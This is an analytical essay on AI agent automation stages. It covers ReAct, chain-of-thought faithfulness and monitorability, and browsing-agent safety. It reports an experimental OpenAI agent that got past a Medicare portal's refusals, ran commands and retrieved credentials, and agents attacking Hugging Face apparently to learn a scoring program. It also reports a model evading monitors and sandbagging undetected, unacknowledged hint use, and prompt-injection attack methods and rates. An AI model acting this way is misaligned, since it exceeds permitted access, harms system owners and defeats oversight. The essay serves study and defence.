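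Because L is unlimited, such a policy would be hard to learn from scratch. Yao and colleagues mainly used PaLM-540B, a large Google language model, without further training, and put a few worked examples in the prompt. The question-answering examples alternated thoughts and calls. For longer tasks, such as finding and cleaning objects in a simulated house, thoughts were sparse and the model chose when to write one.

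### From the Colorado orogeny to the High Plains

One of ReAct's worked examples uses a question from HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining two or more Wikipedia passages. The question is what the elevation range is for the area that the eastern sector of the Colorado orogeny extends into (an orogeny is an episode of mountain building). The agent has three commands: *search* returns the first five sentences of a page, *lookup* finds the next sentence on the page that contains a given phrase, and *finish* submits an answer. The researchers wrote the example's steps by hand for the model to imitate, so the steps show how they meant the method to work.

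| Line | Content | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Thought 1 | Search for the orogeny, find where its eastern sector extends, then find that area's elevation | Analysis and decision |
| Call 1 | Search for "Colorado orogeny" | Acquisition |
| Result 1 | It was an episode of mountain building in and around Colorado | Acquisition |
| Thought 2 | The text doesn't mention the eastern sector, so look that up | Analysis and decision |
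| Call 2 | Look up "eastern sector" | Acquisition |
| Result 2 | The eastern sector extends into the High Plains | Acquisition |
| Thought 3 | The area is the High Plains, so search for their elevation | Analysis and decision |
| Call 3 | Search for "High Plains" | Acquisition |
| Result 3 | The name can refer to two different regions | Acquisition |
| Thought 4 | Search for "High Plains (United States)" instead | Decision |
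| Call 4 | Search for "High Plains (United States)" | Acquisition |
| Result 4 | The land rises from about 1,800 to 7,000 feet | Acquisition |
| Thought 5 | The answer is therefore 1,800 to 7,000 feet | Analysis |
| Call 5 | Finish with "1,800 to 7,000 ft" | Implementation |

Several of these labels are doubtful. Call 4 counts as acquisition because it fetches a page. But adding "(United States)" to the query also identifies which of the two regions the question means, which is analysis, and choosing to send this query is a decision. Only the decision appears in Thought 4. The inference that Colorado is in the United States, so the American region must be the right one, is nowhere in the trace.

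For comparison, Yao and colleagues made a version of the same example with all the thoughts removed and the five calls unchanged. This version has no line that an observer could label as analysis. But each query still depends on someone working out what the previous result left unanswered, and that work now appears only in the wording of the queries.

The last call, *Finish*, is hard to label for another reason. It is an action that ends the run, but calling it also means deciding that the evidence is good enough. In one run that the model produced itself, the question was which of two board games came out first, San Marco or About Time. Searching for San Marco returned a district of Venice, and searching for About Time found no page. The model wrote that About Time was a 2013 film, concluded that San Marco had come first and finished. The answer happened to be correct, so Yao and colleagues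 list the run as a "false positive", a right answer reached through invented reasoning or facts. The agent should have kept searching, since it had found no information about either game, and the trace contains no reason for stopping.

### Reasoning only, acting only, and both

Yao and colleagues removed either the thoughts or the calls from the worked examples to test what each contributed. They did this on HotpotQA, Fever (factual claims to check against Wikipedia), ALFWorld (the simulated house) and WebShop (a simulated online shop). The last two require actions, so they have no reasoning-only version. The figures are percentages of correct answers or completed tasks, and those for ALFWorld come from the best of six prompts.

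| Prompt | HotpotQA | Fever | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning only | 29.4 | 56.3 | – | – |
| Acting only | 25.7 | 58.9 | 45 | 30.1 |
| Both (ReAct) | 27.4 | 60.9 | 71 | 40.0 |

Adding thoughts to actions helped on all four tasks. Adding searches to reasoning helped on Fever but not on HotpotQA. The best HotpotQA result, 35.1 per cent, came from a combination that ran ReAct first and, if it had not finished within seven steps, took the majority answer from 21 reasoning-only attempts. Specialised systems trained on each dataset still did far better, at 67.5 per cent on HotpotQA and 89.5 per cent on Fever.

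The researchers also read 200 HotpotQA runs by hand. Invented facts or reasoning accounted for 56 per cent of the failures with reasoning only and none of those with ReAct. Faulty reasoning, including getting stuck repeating earlier steps, accounted for 47 per cent of ReAct's failures, against 16 per cent with reasoning only. Another 23 per cent of ReAct's failures came from searches that returned nothing useful. Access to Wikipedia thus removed one source of error but made the agent depend on its own choice of queries.

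A Fever example shows what a written thought can add. The claim was that *Reign Over Me* is an American film made in 2010. The agent that wrote thoughts searched for the film, noted that the page gave the year as 2007, and rejected the claim. The acting-only agent ran the same search and accepted the claim.

The explanation for these 2022 results is disputed. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) found that ReAct's success on tasks such as ALFWorld came from the close similarity between the worked examples and the test problems, rather than from interleaving thoughts with actions. Even trivial changes to the examples, such as using synonyms, could affect performance. The 2022 scores are therefore weak evidence that an agent acts better because it writes out its analysis first.

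### Tool calls within the reasoning

In ReAct's question-answering examples, a thought came before nearly every call because the researchers had written the examples that way. Developers now train models to reason. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains that reinforcement learning (training by reward) teaches such models to produce a long chain of thought before they respond. An agent built on such a model follows the same loop as ReAct and can call tools while reasoning, but training now affects how much it writes before each call.

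*PRIOR* (2026) measured the average length of reasoning before a tool call in three sets of training examples. It was 623 tokens (words or parts of words) in the set with few calls, 302 in the set with more and 161 in the set with many. After reinforcement learning, models trained on the second and third sets wrote more before each call in the runs where they still used tools. A short explanation before a call may therefore reflect the training data, so a supervisor can't infer from it that the choice was simple.

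According to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'*, a news report on the system card, some of Astra's successful simulated attacks consisted only of tool calls, with no reasoning text, even at the highest reasoning settings. This resembles ReAct's acting-only condition, except that nobody had removed the thoughts.

Even when an agent writes out its reasoning, the decision may come first. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to predict whether the model would call a tool. The probe predicted the choice with high confidence, in some cases before the model had generated any reasoning. Altering the internal activity that the probe had associated with the choice reversed the behaviour in 7 to 79 per cent of examples, depending on the model and the test, and the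 written reasoning often justified the new choice.

Other experiments found that decisions form while the model reasons. *A Few Neurons Reveal When LLMs Misuse Tools* (2026) looked for signs that a model was about to call a tool it didn't need. In one small model, Qwen3-4B, a probe scored 0.083 at the end of the prompt and 0.676 at the end of the reasoning, on a scale where 1 is perfect. *Why2Speak* (2026) studied models that had to choose whether to intervene. Before the model wrote anything, a probe could read the decision almost perfectly when reasoning was switched off, but when it was switched on, there was little sign of the decision beyond what the input text revealed.

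The order of analysis and decision therefore seems to depend on the model, the task and whether the model reasons in text. An agent may write its assessment before the tool call even though the model had already chosen that call.

### Whether the text reveals what influenced the answer

A supervisor can use an agent's reasoning as a readable analysis stage only if it includes whatever affected the conclusion. Chen and colleagues tested this in 2025 by adding hints to multiple-choice questions and checking whether the models mentioned them. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) repeated the test on 12 open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download.

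Each model answered 498 questions, first without a hint and then with a hint that pointed to a wrong answer. One hint attributed the answer to a Stanford professor, another to the model's own choice in an earlier conversation, and a third to unauthorised access to the answer key. Others placed the answer in the question's metadata or in a description of the automatic grading system. Young counted a hint as having influenced the model if the model changed its answer to the hinted one. Another language model then judged whether the reasoning acknowledged relying on the hint.

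The reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7 per cent of the 10,276 influenced answers. The rate for individual models ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 per cent and was not strongly related to their size. It also depended on the hint, and was 79.4 per cent for the unauthorised answer key, 53.9 per cent for the professor and only 35.5 per cent for the model's own supposed earlier answer.

Young reports that Chen and colleagues found much lower rates, 25 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 per cent for DeepSeek-R1. His own figure for DeepSeek-R1 was 74.8 per cent. He attributes the difference to his more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgement. The definition clearly affects the rate. A second method, which mostly searched for keywords, gave 82.6 per cent overall, and 97.3 per cent instead of 53.9 for the professor hint. A model can mention the professor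 without admitting that the professor's opinion decided the answer. Young did not check either method against human judgements, so the exact rates are uncertain.

A supervisor who reads only the agent's final answer would miss most mentions of the hint. In a rougher count based on keywords, about 87.5 per cent of the reasoning texts mentioned it, but only 28.6 per cent of the final answers did. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the figures were 93 per cent and zero.

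*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects to the hint test because reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. A hint may change the steps the model writes, and the model may then reach its answer through those steps. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), a Brazilian news report, describes research by Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava that supports this. For some models, more than half of the explanations that failed the hint test were faithful by other measures.

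This is a good objection to calling every omission a false explanation, but it helps a supervisor less. An agent reads many web pages, and a confidently worded sentence on one of them could act like a hint. If the agent's written reasoning omits that sentence, the supervisor can still check whether the steps make sense, but won't know which source to distrust.

### Reasoning that is getting harder to monitor

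The agent's written reasoning can also help a supervisor tell whether the agent is about to do something forbidden, even if the text leaves out some influences on its decisions. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) recommended monitoring this reasoning alongside other methods, but warned that the opportunity to do so might be fragile.

In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* reported early tests of whether models could change their reasoning on request. One task, according to The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning*, was to answer a genetics question without using the word "chromosome" in the reasoning. Most of the more than 13 models tested succeeded less than 10 per cent of the time. OpenAI took this as good news because a model that can't control its reasoning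 will struggle to hide anything from a monitor.

Six months later, the results for Astra were worse. Financial Express reports from the system card that Astra changed its reasoning as instructed in 60.9 per cent of cases when the reasoning was 750 to 1,250 tokens long, compared with 16.1 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and 1.7 per cent for GPT-5.5 Thinking. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for Astra, published in September, states that the model's monitorability has decreased. Astra was less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in its reasoning. When testers pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in an evaluation without being detected, and it sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors on sabotage tasks.

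OpenAI adds that these findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring. It found no evidence that Astra hides messages in ordinary-looking text, and in its alignment tests Astra broke security and safety restrictions less often than Sol. The results make an innocent-looking chain of thought weaker evidence that nothing is wrong, though they don't show that Astra routinely conceals its reasons. OpenAI concludes that developers need auditing methods beyond reading the chain of thought.

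Later reports suggest that the problem extends beyond one model. In November, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) said it expects models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more capable. It bases this on how well models reason without writing and how well they can control what they write, both of which are imperfect proxies. In December, the UK's AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make AI systems monitorable were weakening in its pre-release tests.

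Model architecture could make matters worse. Fortune (2026) reported that several safety experts were alarmed that OpenAI's Astra uses looped transformers, which can do more of their computation without writing text. They worried less about Astra itself than about other companies extending the technique until models' reasoning became completely opaque.

Training may also be able to reverse some of the decline. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra training stage that rewards a model when its reasoning is informative about its output. This stage improved monitorability in all three models whose reasoning the researchers had deliberately made harder to monitor. It also helped monitors predict unsafe responses from models whose reasoning the researchers had not degraded.

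But more text doesn't always help the reader. Exame reports a simulated security test by the UK institute in which one OpenAI model checked records of Astra's violations. The checking model missed 19 per cent of them when it saw only Astra's actions and 51 per cent when it also saw the full reasoning. The system card gives neither the number of records nor an explanation. In other experiments, reasoning helped monitors catch problems they would otherwise have missed. In this test, the reasoning may have provided a plausible excuse for actions that looked suspicious without it. A person might react the same way, but the test used only a model as the reader.

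### Human overlap and the harness

Human stages overlap too, which is the best reply to the claim that the stages have collapsed. Yao and colleagues modelled ReAct on people, giving the example of a cook who notices that everything is cut, decides to heat the water, and opens a cookbook when unsure about the next step. *Before Agents Decide* (Liu, Padmanabhan and Viswanathan, 2026) applies the idea of an epistemic action, a term from cognitive science for an action that improves the basis for a later choice. Someone who turns an object round to see its other side is gathering information, but has already judged that the visible side is not enough. The query for "High Plains (United States)" combines stages in the same way. Parasuraman and colleagues allowed for such overlap from the start, so it doesn't refute their model.

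The harness is another reason to keep the stages, because a tool call is only text until a program runs it. Yao and colleagues relied on this for safety. They limited their agents to Wikipedia and WebShop and gave them no dangerous actions, so an agent could not edit an article or buy a real product. The same policy generated both thoughts and calls, but it did not control what the calls could do.

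This reply works for the boundary before action implementation, but not for the one between analysis and decision, where the aviation and laboratory studies suggested that automation may become more harmful. It fails there because the harness receives the assessment and the choice together, after the model has made both.

### The three tests applied to ReAct

ReAct mostly fails the assignment test. Of the 14 lines in the Colorado example, only the four search results clearly fit one stage. Most of the thoughts join an assessment to a choice with the word "so", and the queries depend on both. *Decision-Centric Research* (2026) notes a related difficulty, that an assessor must identify the alternatives and the criterion before judging whether the evidence supported a decision embedded in a reasoning trace. Thought 4 includes neither the alternatives nor the criterion.

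Whether a designer can set the level of automation depends on the stage. As with the shop agent, a designer can make action implementation manual by removing the relevant commands. Analysis is harder to remove. With the acting-only prompt, the agent still interpreted each result and chose the next query, but it stopped writing its interpretation down. A designer could lower the level of analysis by having the agent return the passages it finds and leave the answer to the user, but the level could not fall to zero as long as the agent chooses its own queries.

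ReAct passes the inspection test at the boundary before a tool call, because the harness can hold the call while a person reads the preceding thought. Yao and colleagues also report an ALFWorld game that the agent failed at first, then completed after a person deleted an invented sentence from one thought and added hints to another. This is a single demonstration, but it shows that later steps can depend on the written analysis.

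There is no such pause between analysis and decision, since the model often writes both in one sentence. A developer could add one by having the model output only its assessment, which a supervisor would have to approve before the agent chose its next step. But in Young's experiment, the reasoning did not acknowledge the hint in about 30 per cent of the answers that the hint influenced, so a supervisor could approve an assessment that omits what changed the model's conclusion.

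## Searching and browsing agents, where looking something up is an action

A browsing agent, which opens web pages, follows links and fills in forms, gathers information by sending requests to other people's computers, and those requests can have effects. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent assigned to look up health statistics ended up running commands on an Australian government server. Many designers rely on a distinction between reading information and changing it, as with Yao and colleagues' agents, which could search Wikipedia but not edit it. Information acquisition looks like the safest of the four stages to hand over because it seems harmless. Parasuraman and colleagues' advice to automate it heavily in air traffic control fits this view, since a radar sweep does not move the aircraft.

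### Actions that only sense

The standard mathematical model of choice under incomplete information is the partially observable Markov decision process. It assumes that the world is in some state s, which the agent can't see directly. Each action a affects both the state and what the agent observes. The transition probability, T(s′ | s, a), is the probability that the action moves the world from s to s′. The observation probability, O(o | s′, a), is the probability that the agent then receives observation o.

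An action is pure sensing if it always leaves the state as it was, so that T(s | s, a) = 1 for every s. It can change only the agent's belief b(s), the probability that the agent gives to each state. After any action, the agent updates its belief by the rule

b′(s′) ∝ O(o | s′, a) × Σ_s T(s′ | s, a) b(s)

The sum gives the predicted probability that the world is in state s′ after the action, and the first factor corrects that prediction using the observation. Pure sensing doesn't change the state, so the sum is b(s′) and the formula reduces to Bayes' rule.

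*Planning and Acting in Partially Observable Stochastic Domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) gives an example in which a tiger is behind one of two doors. An agent loses 100 points for opening the tiger's door and earns 10 for opening the other. Listening loses it 1 point and indicates the tiger's door correctly 85 per cent of the time. Listening doesn't move the tiger, so it is pure sensing. An agent that opens a door at once can expect to lose 45 points. If it first hears the tiger on the left, opening the right-hand door still has an expected value of −6.5. If it hears the tiger on the left again, the probability that the tiger is there rises to about 97 per cent, and the expected value of opening the right-hand door rises to about +6.7.

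In this model, looking first can waste points but can't otherwise do harm. The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free evidence never lowers the expected result of an agent that updates by Bayes' rule and then takes the best action, since the agent could always act as it would have without the evidence. This is a good argument for treating acquisition as the low-risk stage, but it assumes that looking changes nothing and that the agent uses what it sees only as evidence. The model also doesn't represent permission separately, so reading a confidential file is the same as reading a public one unless the designer adds a penalty for it.

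### What a request gives away

If a company's lawyer asks an agent whether the company may legally buy a named rival, the agent's searches disclose the plan to the search provider, and perhaps to the owners of specialist databases. Whether a search like this counts as a transition depends on whether the designer includes what other people know in the state.

Most lookups, such as a query about the elevation of the High Plains, disclose nothing that matters. The danger grows with the private information the agent holds. A web address can contain almost any text, so an agent that opens an address ending in a customer's card number has sent the number to whoever runs the site. An agent that can read any page can therefore send data out even if it has no tool for sending messages.

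### Lookups that change a record

Looking something up can change it. When a lender checks a credit file for a loan application, the check can leave an entry that lowers the borrower's score. Opening a message marks it as read, and the recipient may then overlook it. In 2005, Google released a browser add-on called Web Accelerator, which sped up browsing by fetching the links on a page in advance. Some web applications used ordinary links for deleting items, so the add-on deleted users' data when it fetched those links.

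An access can also be wrong even if it changes nothing. Someone who reads a confidential file and puts it back leaves the file as it was, so the transition effect doesn't capture what they did wrong. The Australian case involved both problems.

### The Medicare statistics portal

IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) reproduces much of OpenAI's statement about the case. The model was experimental, and OpenAI did not intend to release it. It ran without the full safeguards of the company's public products. Its task was to use published statistics to research government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in Victorian communities. OpenAI gives its models many such questions to train them to find and interpret public information.

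According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, a timeline based on documents tabled in the Australian parliament, the agent then tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Early on 19 June, Australian time, it turned to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a portal where researchers look up totals from the national health insurance scheme. Officials quoted in Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* said that the portal refused the agent some information and that the agent got around the blocks. It found it could make the server carry out instructions sent through the public reporting interface, without an account or password.

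The agent then ran commands, listed files, read parts of the service's program files and settings, and retrieved internal files and aggregate statistics. It also wrote to the server. According to OpenAI's email to the Australian authorities, the model created a small test file and read it back. In the email, OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had accessed credentials (passwords or keys), but its later statement lists credentials among the things the model retrieved. In both, OpenAI reported no evidence of access to patient records.

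According to OpenAI, the model did all this while still looking for the information it had set out to find. The whole run was therefore information acquisition in purpose, although running commands and creating a file were action implementation in effect. The agent ran the commands and created the file through the same interface that handles statistical queries.

OpenAI found the access only in August, when it reviewed old runs after its agents' July attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the attack for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, they found that the attack's main aim seemed to be learning how the test's scoring program worked.

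OpenAI's security team had documented the Medicare case by 12 August. On 10 September, it emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for the portal, at an address meant for security tip-offs from the public. Staff found the email almost 36 hours later. They confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening, 88 days after the access. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the case public on 24 September. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) described the case as possibly the first known instance of an AI agent hacking a government website.

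At a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, called the breach "not super-sophisticated". Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) reports that he also agreed the breach might have gone undiscovered without OpenAI's email. He said the company had delayed because it wanted to understand more of the facts first, and promised it would now notify those affected even with partial information. According to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*, he told the committee that OpenAI now monitored models in real time during tests, with an alarm for unintended use of the internet, and that this monitoring had allowed it to alert the New South Wales government to another case within 48 hours.

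The direct damage seems to have been small. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that Albanese described the direct implications as minor in November, when his government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review into the case. The government had not published the full review, so the public account of what the agent did came mostly from OpenAI. The case also involved an internal model with fewer safeguards, so we can't infer from it how often released products do the same.

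### When reading becomes trespass

OpenAI disclosed contacts with other Australian sites, and in several of them the limit of permitted reading is less clear. The last row of the table comes from TechRadar's *OpenAI sends staggeringly casual email to Australian government wishing it the ‘best’*, and the other rows come from the statement in IT-Online.

| Site | How the agents got the data | What they received |
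|---|---|---|
| Australian Institute of Health and Welfare | Third-party browsing and download services, and direct queries for chart data | Aggregate statistics that appear to have been public |
| New South Wales crime statistics bureau | Requests through a public map, which supplies credentials to visitors' browsers | Settings, operational logs and website metadata |
| Victorian health information agency | An access key that had been left exposed | Settings and aggregate survey statistics |
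| New South Wales fire history service | Specially written queries | Clues to database metadata not meant for the public |

The crime map gives credentials to anyone who opens it, so an agent that used them did in one sense what every visitor's browser does. But the server also returned operational logs, which few people would expect a crime map to publish. OpenAI says it is unclear how much of the Victorian data should have been accessible, because that depends on the agency's policies. When the Medicare case became public, the deputy prime minister said the contacts with the first three sites appeared entirely normal and involved only public information, but OpenAI's later account is less reassuring about two of them.

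A rule that an agent may read anything public is therefore hard to apply. A server may return a file because its owner meant to publish it or because someone misconfigured the server, and the reply can look the same either way. People face this problem too, but a person who found an exposed key would have some reason to stop and ask whose it was. An agent needs a rule for such cases, or a harness that stops it.

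### Text that redirects the agent

The third departure from pure sensing happens after the request, when the result reaches the model. In a prompt injection, the agent treats text in the material it reads as an instruction. Suppose the courier's tracking page in the shop example has a notes field, where an attacker has written that replacements for lost parcels must go to a different address. The harness adds the page to the model's context like any other result. Developers mark which parts of the context come from the user and which come from a tool, and they train models to give the user's instructions priority, but an ordinary agent loop doesn't enforce that priority. If the model follows the note, its next tool call sends the replacement to the attacker.

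Good's proof doesn't cover this agent. An agent that used the note only as evidence would conclude that someone had written those words on the page, and might reasonably become suspicious. A language model chooses its next action from the whole context, so the note can affect the choice without any check on whether it is true or who wrote it. An injected instruction can also replace the agent's goal, whereas the icing aid's wrong diagnosis misled pilots about the aircraft but didn't change what they were trying to do.

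An attacker can also instruct the agent to open an address that contains the customer's details, and the agent will disclose them while appearing only to read another page. Some designs, including CaMeL, limit what untrusted text can influence by fixing the plan before the agent reads that text.

Measured success rates for these attacks vary widely. In August 2025, Anthropic reported testing its browsing agent, Claude for Chrome, on 123 cases covering 29 attack scenarios. Attacks succeeded 23.6 per cent of the time without its safeguards and 11.2 per cent with them. In *WASP* (Evtimov and colleagues, 2025), a test of web agents, agents started to follow injected instructions in 16 to 86 per cent of cases, depending on the model and setup, but completed the attacker's goal in at most 17 per cent. The agents appeared safer partly because they were bad at long tasks, and that protection could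 disappear as they improve.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) reports that attacks succeeded much more often with repeated attempts when the model was operating a computer through its graphical interface with extended reasoning on. Without added safeguards, the success rate rose from 17.8 per cent for a single attempt to 78.6 per cent when the attacker had 200. With safeguards, it was still 57.1 per cent after 200 attempts. If every attempt had an independent 17.8 per cent chance, about 98 per cent of attacks would have succeeded within 20 attempts. The actual rate without safeguards was lower even after 200, which suggests that attacks almost always failed in some scenarios and succeeded quickly in others. The same kind of attack never succeeded in a coding environment.

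These tests measure how agents respond to hijacking attempts, not how often they encounter them in ordinary browsing. The Opus 4.6 figures date from February 2026, and later models may resist better. But an attacker who puts instructions on a popular page gets a new attempt with every agent that reads it, so even a low success rate can matter.

### Labels for harmless reading

The web has had a way of marking harmless requests for decades. Every request under HTTP, the standard that browsers and websites use to communicate, has a method. GET normally fetches a page, POST submits data and DELETE removes something. *HTTP Semantics* (Fielding, Nottingham and Reschke, 2022), the current standard, classes GET and three other methods as "safe", meaning that the client neither requests nor expects a change on the server. This is meant to let search engines collect pages automatically without breaking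 anything.

The classification is a convention that website developers have to follow, and the protocol can't enforce it. The standard allows a safe request to have side effects, such as an entry in a log, and doesn't hold the client accountable for effects it didn't request. In the Web Accelerator case, the applications were largely at fault because they had put deletion behind a GET request. The same excuse wouldn't cover an agent that learned that a certain GET request makes a server run a command and then sent it for that purpose. The classification is also too strict in places, since many search forms use POST for harmless queries. A harness that allows only safe methods would block those queries but still let a GET request carry private data in its address.

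The Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools, labels tools rather than requests. A tool's maker can declare that the tool only reads data, that it may destroy data, that repeating a call has no further effect, or that it deals with outside parties. Model Context Protocol (2026), a post by the project, explains that the first three labels mostly help the client, the software that connects to the tool, decide whether to ask for confirmation before a call. The last label also matters after the call, because the result may contain untrusted text. The post recommends treating anything considered external to a tool as a possible source of such text. By default, a client should assume that a tool without labels can change things.

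The accuracy of all these labels depends on the tool's maker. *Class ToolAnnotations*, in the Model Context Protocol's official programming documentation, calls them hints that may not describe the tool's behaviour accurately, and tells clients never to base decisions about tool use on labels from untrusted servers. The maker of a malicious tool could label it read-only even though it deletes files.

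A label applied in good faith can also mislead, because it describes the tool in general and the effect depends on the particular query and the server that receives it. A maker could reasonably mark a tool as read-only because it is meant for querying a statistics portal. If the portal has a flaw like the one in the Medicare service, a query can still write a file.

A read-only label also doesn't show whether data can leave the system. MCP Blog (2026) describes proposals to separately label tools that can send data out, such as by email or upload, because the open-world label currently covers both that risk and the risk of reading untrusted text. Another proposal would label the results of calls. Once an agent had read something sensitive, the rest of its session would count as at least equally sensitive. A client could then allow web searches before the agent opened a customer's file and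 block them afterwards. This would suit browsing better than a fixed label, since the risk of a search depends on what the agent has already read.

### Limits outside the model

A developer can also limit an agent to a list of addresses. Code outside the model enforces the list, so if the code works, the agent can't connect directly to any other address, even if a web page contains instructions to do so. The developer doesn't have to rely on a tool maker's description, but still has to trust the sites on the list.

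This might not have prevented the Medicare access, because anyone listing sites for research on Australian medicine spending would probably have included the Medicare statistics portal. The list also needs to exclude services that fetch pages on a visitor's behalf, because an agent that can reach one may be able to reach much of the web through it. OpenAI's agents used such services to obtain statistics from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Permitted sites that let the public post comments or reviews can also contain injected text.

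After the Australian cases, OpenAI went further and blocked live internet access in the research environments concerned, serving web pages from stored copies instead. Opening a stored copy comes close to pure sensing because the original site receives no request, so the agent can't disclose anything to it, change its records or get past its access controls. If the store fetches missing pages on demand, however, the agent could send requests to the site indirectly. A stored page can still contain an injected instruction, but the agent has fewer ways to act on it without a live connection or other powerful tools.

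Stored copies can be out of date, and a portal that calculates a table for each query may have no finished page to store. These limits are acceptable when a developer is training a model to do research, but the shop agent needs the parcel's current location, so it has to query the courier.

### Purpose, effect and the three tests

Whether a browsing agent passes the assignment test depends on whether the observer sorts its steps by purpose or by effect. Both methods usually put a search-engine query in the same stage. They gave different results in the Medicare run, where every step was meant to gather information but some steps ran commands on someone else's server. Sorting by purpose would have put the run in the stage that designers worry about least. A supervisor concerned with safety should therefore sort by effect, even though the effect may not appear in the log until after the call.

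The setting test gives different results on the live web and in a closed store. With stored pages and no other tools, a designer can fully automate acquisition and leave action implementation to people. On the live web, removing the tools for buying, editing and sending lowers the level of implementation but can't guarantee that it reaches zero, because a request meant only to read a page may also carry out an action. The same applies to deep research assistants, which are supposed to produce only a report. Prompt injection lets an outsider influence which decisions the machine makes, but the level of decision selection stays the same because the machine still makes as many of the decisions.

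The boundary between acquisition and analysis is the easiest place to inspect what an agent retrieves. The harness receives a search result as a separate block of text before the model does, so a filter or a person can check it for injected instructions or remove parts of it. In this respect a browsing agent resembles older automation. But a filter can miss a well-disguised instruction, and it checks the result only after the request has gone out. To catch harmful requests, the harness also has to check them before sending them.

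Information Age reports that OpenAI's later review covered billions of training and evaluation runs. Nobody can read every call at that scale, but a rule could select calls for a person to review, and a refusal from a server would be an obvious trigger. If the harness had held further requests to the Medicare portal after the first few refusals, a person could have looked at the case before the agent found another way in. But websites often refuse automated visitors for ordinary reasons, so the rule would also stop many harmless searches. A narrower rule could let the agent try other sites and require approval only when it returned to the one that had refused it.

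## Deep research assistants, which gather and analyse but do not act

A deep research assistant is an agent that searches and reads for several minutes, then writes a long report with citations. OpenAI released one in ChatGPT in February 2025, and Google offers another in its Gemini assistant. These assistants seem to follow Parasuraman and colleagues' advice for air traffic control, since they automate acquisition and analysis and leave decisions to people. Among common agent designs, they come closest to automation that stops after the second stage. But when a report ranks the options or recommends one, the assistant also automates part of the decision.

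### From question to report

Suppose a couple with three children want a new car. Google advertises its Deep Research for this use, saying it "can help you decide on a new ride for your family". In ChatGPT, the couple describe what they need. They can also attach files and name websites as the only permitted sources or as preferred ones. According to the November 2026 version of OpenAI's help page *Deep research in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT may then ask clarifying questions, and it proposes a research plan that the couple can edit. While the agent works, they can follow its progress, interrupt it, and change its focus or sources. The finished report links to its sources and comes with an activity history.

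Gemini works similarly. Google's *Use Deep Research in Gemini Apps* describes a plan with one button to edit it and another to start the research, and says a report usually takes 5 to 10 minutes. Popular Science's *How to use Google Deep Research to save hours of time* adds that Gemini revises the plan after each suggestion from the user and shows websites on screen as it looks at them.

The harness provides these checkpoints, not the model. OpenAI's developer guide, *Deep research*, warns that when a developer calls the model directly, it starts researching without asking for missing information. A developer who wants clarifying questions has to add that step. Google's developer version has a setting that keeps the agent planning. Schmid explains in *How to use Deep Research with the Gemini API* that the developer must switch this setting off to approve the plan, and that sending "go ahead"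 is not enough.

An approved plan still leaves many choices to the agent. OpenAI's *Introducing deep research* (2025) explains that the company trained the original model by reinforcement learning on hard browsing and reasoning tasks, from which it learned to plan a series of steps, backtrack and react to what it found. In *How Deep Research Works* (2025), a talk by two members of Google's team, Sridhar and Selvan use the question of how to get an athletic scholarship for shot put to show that an agent has to plan around missing evidence. A user can't approve those steps in advance because nobody yet knows which evidence will be missing.

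So the agent decides what to search for, what to discard and when to stop. With the shop agent, it seemed possible to separate such decisions about the next step from decisions about the order itself, but that is harder here. Google advertises that its assistant ranks results and filters out "the noise". If the agent filters out the only page about a suitable car, the couple will never consider that car, although neither they nor the agent decided against it.

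### The same question asked for facts and for advice

The couple could ask which new cars under £30,000 fit three child seats, and what their crash-test ratings and running costs are. Or they could ask which new car under £30,000 they should buy for three children. The agent would have the same tools and permissions either way. On the ten-point scale, a complete table of suitable cars is step 2, where the computer offers every option. A table that leaves some out is step 3, where the computer narrows the options to a few, and a recommendation is step 4. The couple's wording therefore sets the level of decision selection, and the harness does not enforce it.

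An agent may also pick a winner when nobody asked for one. In *How Web Research Agents Interpret User Priorities*, Sharma and Suchdev (2026) had two agents, one built on an OpenAI model and one on an Anthropic model, compare Microsoft and Alphabet as businesses over the next five years. Some prompts asked for special attention to long-term growth, some to long-term resilience, and some gave no priority. Each agent ran each version six times, producing 36 reports. Six reports made an overall choice, though no prompt asked for one. All six came from the OpenAI agent and favoured Microsoft, and two of them answered prompts that gave no priority.

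The prompts about growth also did not specify how to judge it. Four reports from the OpenAI agent considered risk or predictability and ranked Microsoft higher on growth. Two from the Anthropic agent used how fast each company was growing and ranked Alphabet higher. Neither agent asked what the user meant. A reader with only one of these reports would get a definite ranking based on a criterion the agent had chosen. Sharma and Suchdev suggest that agents show users their proposed criteria before the research begins, and the editable plan in ChatGPT and Gemini would be an obvious place for them.

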